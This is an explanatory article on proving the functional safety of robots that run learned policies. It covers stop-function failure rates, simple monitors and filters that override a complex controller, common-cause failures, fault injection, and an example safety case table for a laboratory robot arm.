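Engineers show by calculation that a system meets the higher performance levels. They start from the known failure rates of components, then account for backup parts and for faults that the system detects. ISO published a technical report on one such method in March 2026. For a stop function, engineers add the failure rates of everything it depends on. According to DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, this includes the sensor, the logic and every drive whose motion could hurt somebody at that spot.

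In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) give failure rates for an emergency stop made by Siemens, their employer. The button has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller with its input and output modules has 5. Together that is one dangerous failure in about 170 million hours, which is too rare to confirm by waiting for failures. The team then built a chain of similar parts around a Unitree G1 humanoid. They could calculate the failure rate up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller. The robot's own balance controller has no established failure rate, so the complete stop has no performance level. A voice stop has the same problem because it depends on a learned recogniser.

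A policy doesn't need a known failure rate if a simpler system checks what it does. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a complex controller may run only while a monitor confirms that the robot is in a state where safety can be enforced. Otherwise, a simpler, well-understood controller takes over.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a wall at speed v, x is the distance left, and the brakes can slow the arm at a rate a. The monitor computes

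h = x − v²/(2a)

and lets the policy continue only while h is above zero, with a margin for the distance the arm covers before the next check. An engineer can prove that this arm won't hit the wall whatever the policy outputs, as long as the brakes and the distance sensor work. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes filters based on the same idea, which change the policy's action as little as possible to keep the robot safe.

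Such proofs depend on correct measurements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes software that surrounds the gripper and each object with an imaginary ellipsoid, keeps the gripper's ellipsoid clear of the obstacles, and stops the robot if no safe action exists. If the software misjudges where an object is, the proof no longer applies. *Intervention-Robust VLA* adds that a filter's corrections can move the robot into situations its demonstrations never covered, so a developer has to test the policy with the filter on.

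Trials don't have to show as low a failure rate if the robot has fixed limits on speed and force. If it can't hit anyone hard enough to injure them, a missed "stop" is mostly a nuisance, and a failure rate of 1.5% may be acceptable, though it would be far too high without such limits.

A second, separate stop adds less protection if the same fault can disable both stops, and few systems are fully independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that two independent sensing systems, each failing once in 10,000 hours, would fail together only once in 100 million hours. Ding, Cui and colleagues mention a cautious assumption from safety engineering, that 10% of failures affect both channels at once. Under that assumption, both systems would fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as if they were independent.

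Fault injection, or causing faults on purpose, can reveal such shared weaknesses. A developer can unplug the microphone, freeze a camera image, crash the policy or delay the stop signal, and check that the robot holds still each time. One of the five radio tests in *Athena* enabled only one type of radio link. The test had no reported failures in 1,000 switches, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in that situation. Fault injection can't produce an overall failure rate, because nobody knows how often each fault will occur in use.

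Field records help with that, but they leave out commands the robot never recognised. Developers can look for indirect signs of these missed commands, such as a person pressing the stop button a few seconds after a loud sound that the recogniser did not register as a command.

### The safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of arguments, backed by evidence, that others can check, and develops reusable patterns for a learned driving system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) discusses AMLAS, an established method for learned components. AMLAS requires the argument to cover the whole system and the place where it operates, so a good score for the policy alone is not enough.

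For a robot arm in a laboratory, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed "stop" can't cause a serious injury | Verified limits on speed and force, and a list of permitted objects | Somebody hands the robot a scalpel |
| The arm stops before it reaches a person | A scanner rated PL d, and braking distances measured with the heaviest load | A heavier gripper |
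| The arm halts on at least 98% of spoken stops | 200 clean trials with randomly drawn speakers, noise and moments | A new microphone, or a language missing from the trials |
| Halting doesn't make the arm drop things | Incident counts from mid-task stops with each type of object | A new type of object |
| The evidence applies to the current software | A full repeat of the tests for each checkpoint | An update without new tests |

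The last column matters because a learned robot and its surroundings keep changing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes projects that connect the safety case to monitoring during use. One of them, a system for cars called SMIRK, monitors for inputs unlike its training data. In others, a change in operating conditions triggers a new safety evaluation. If the laboratory's records show people repeatedly reaching for the button after shouting "stop", the 98% claim is in doubt, and the developer should withdraw it until new trials support it.
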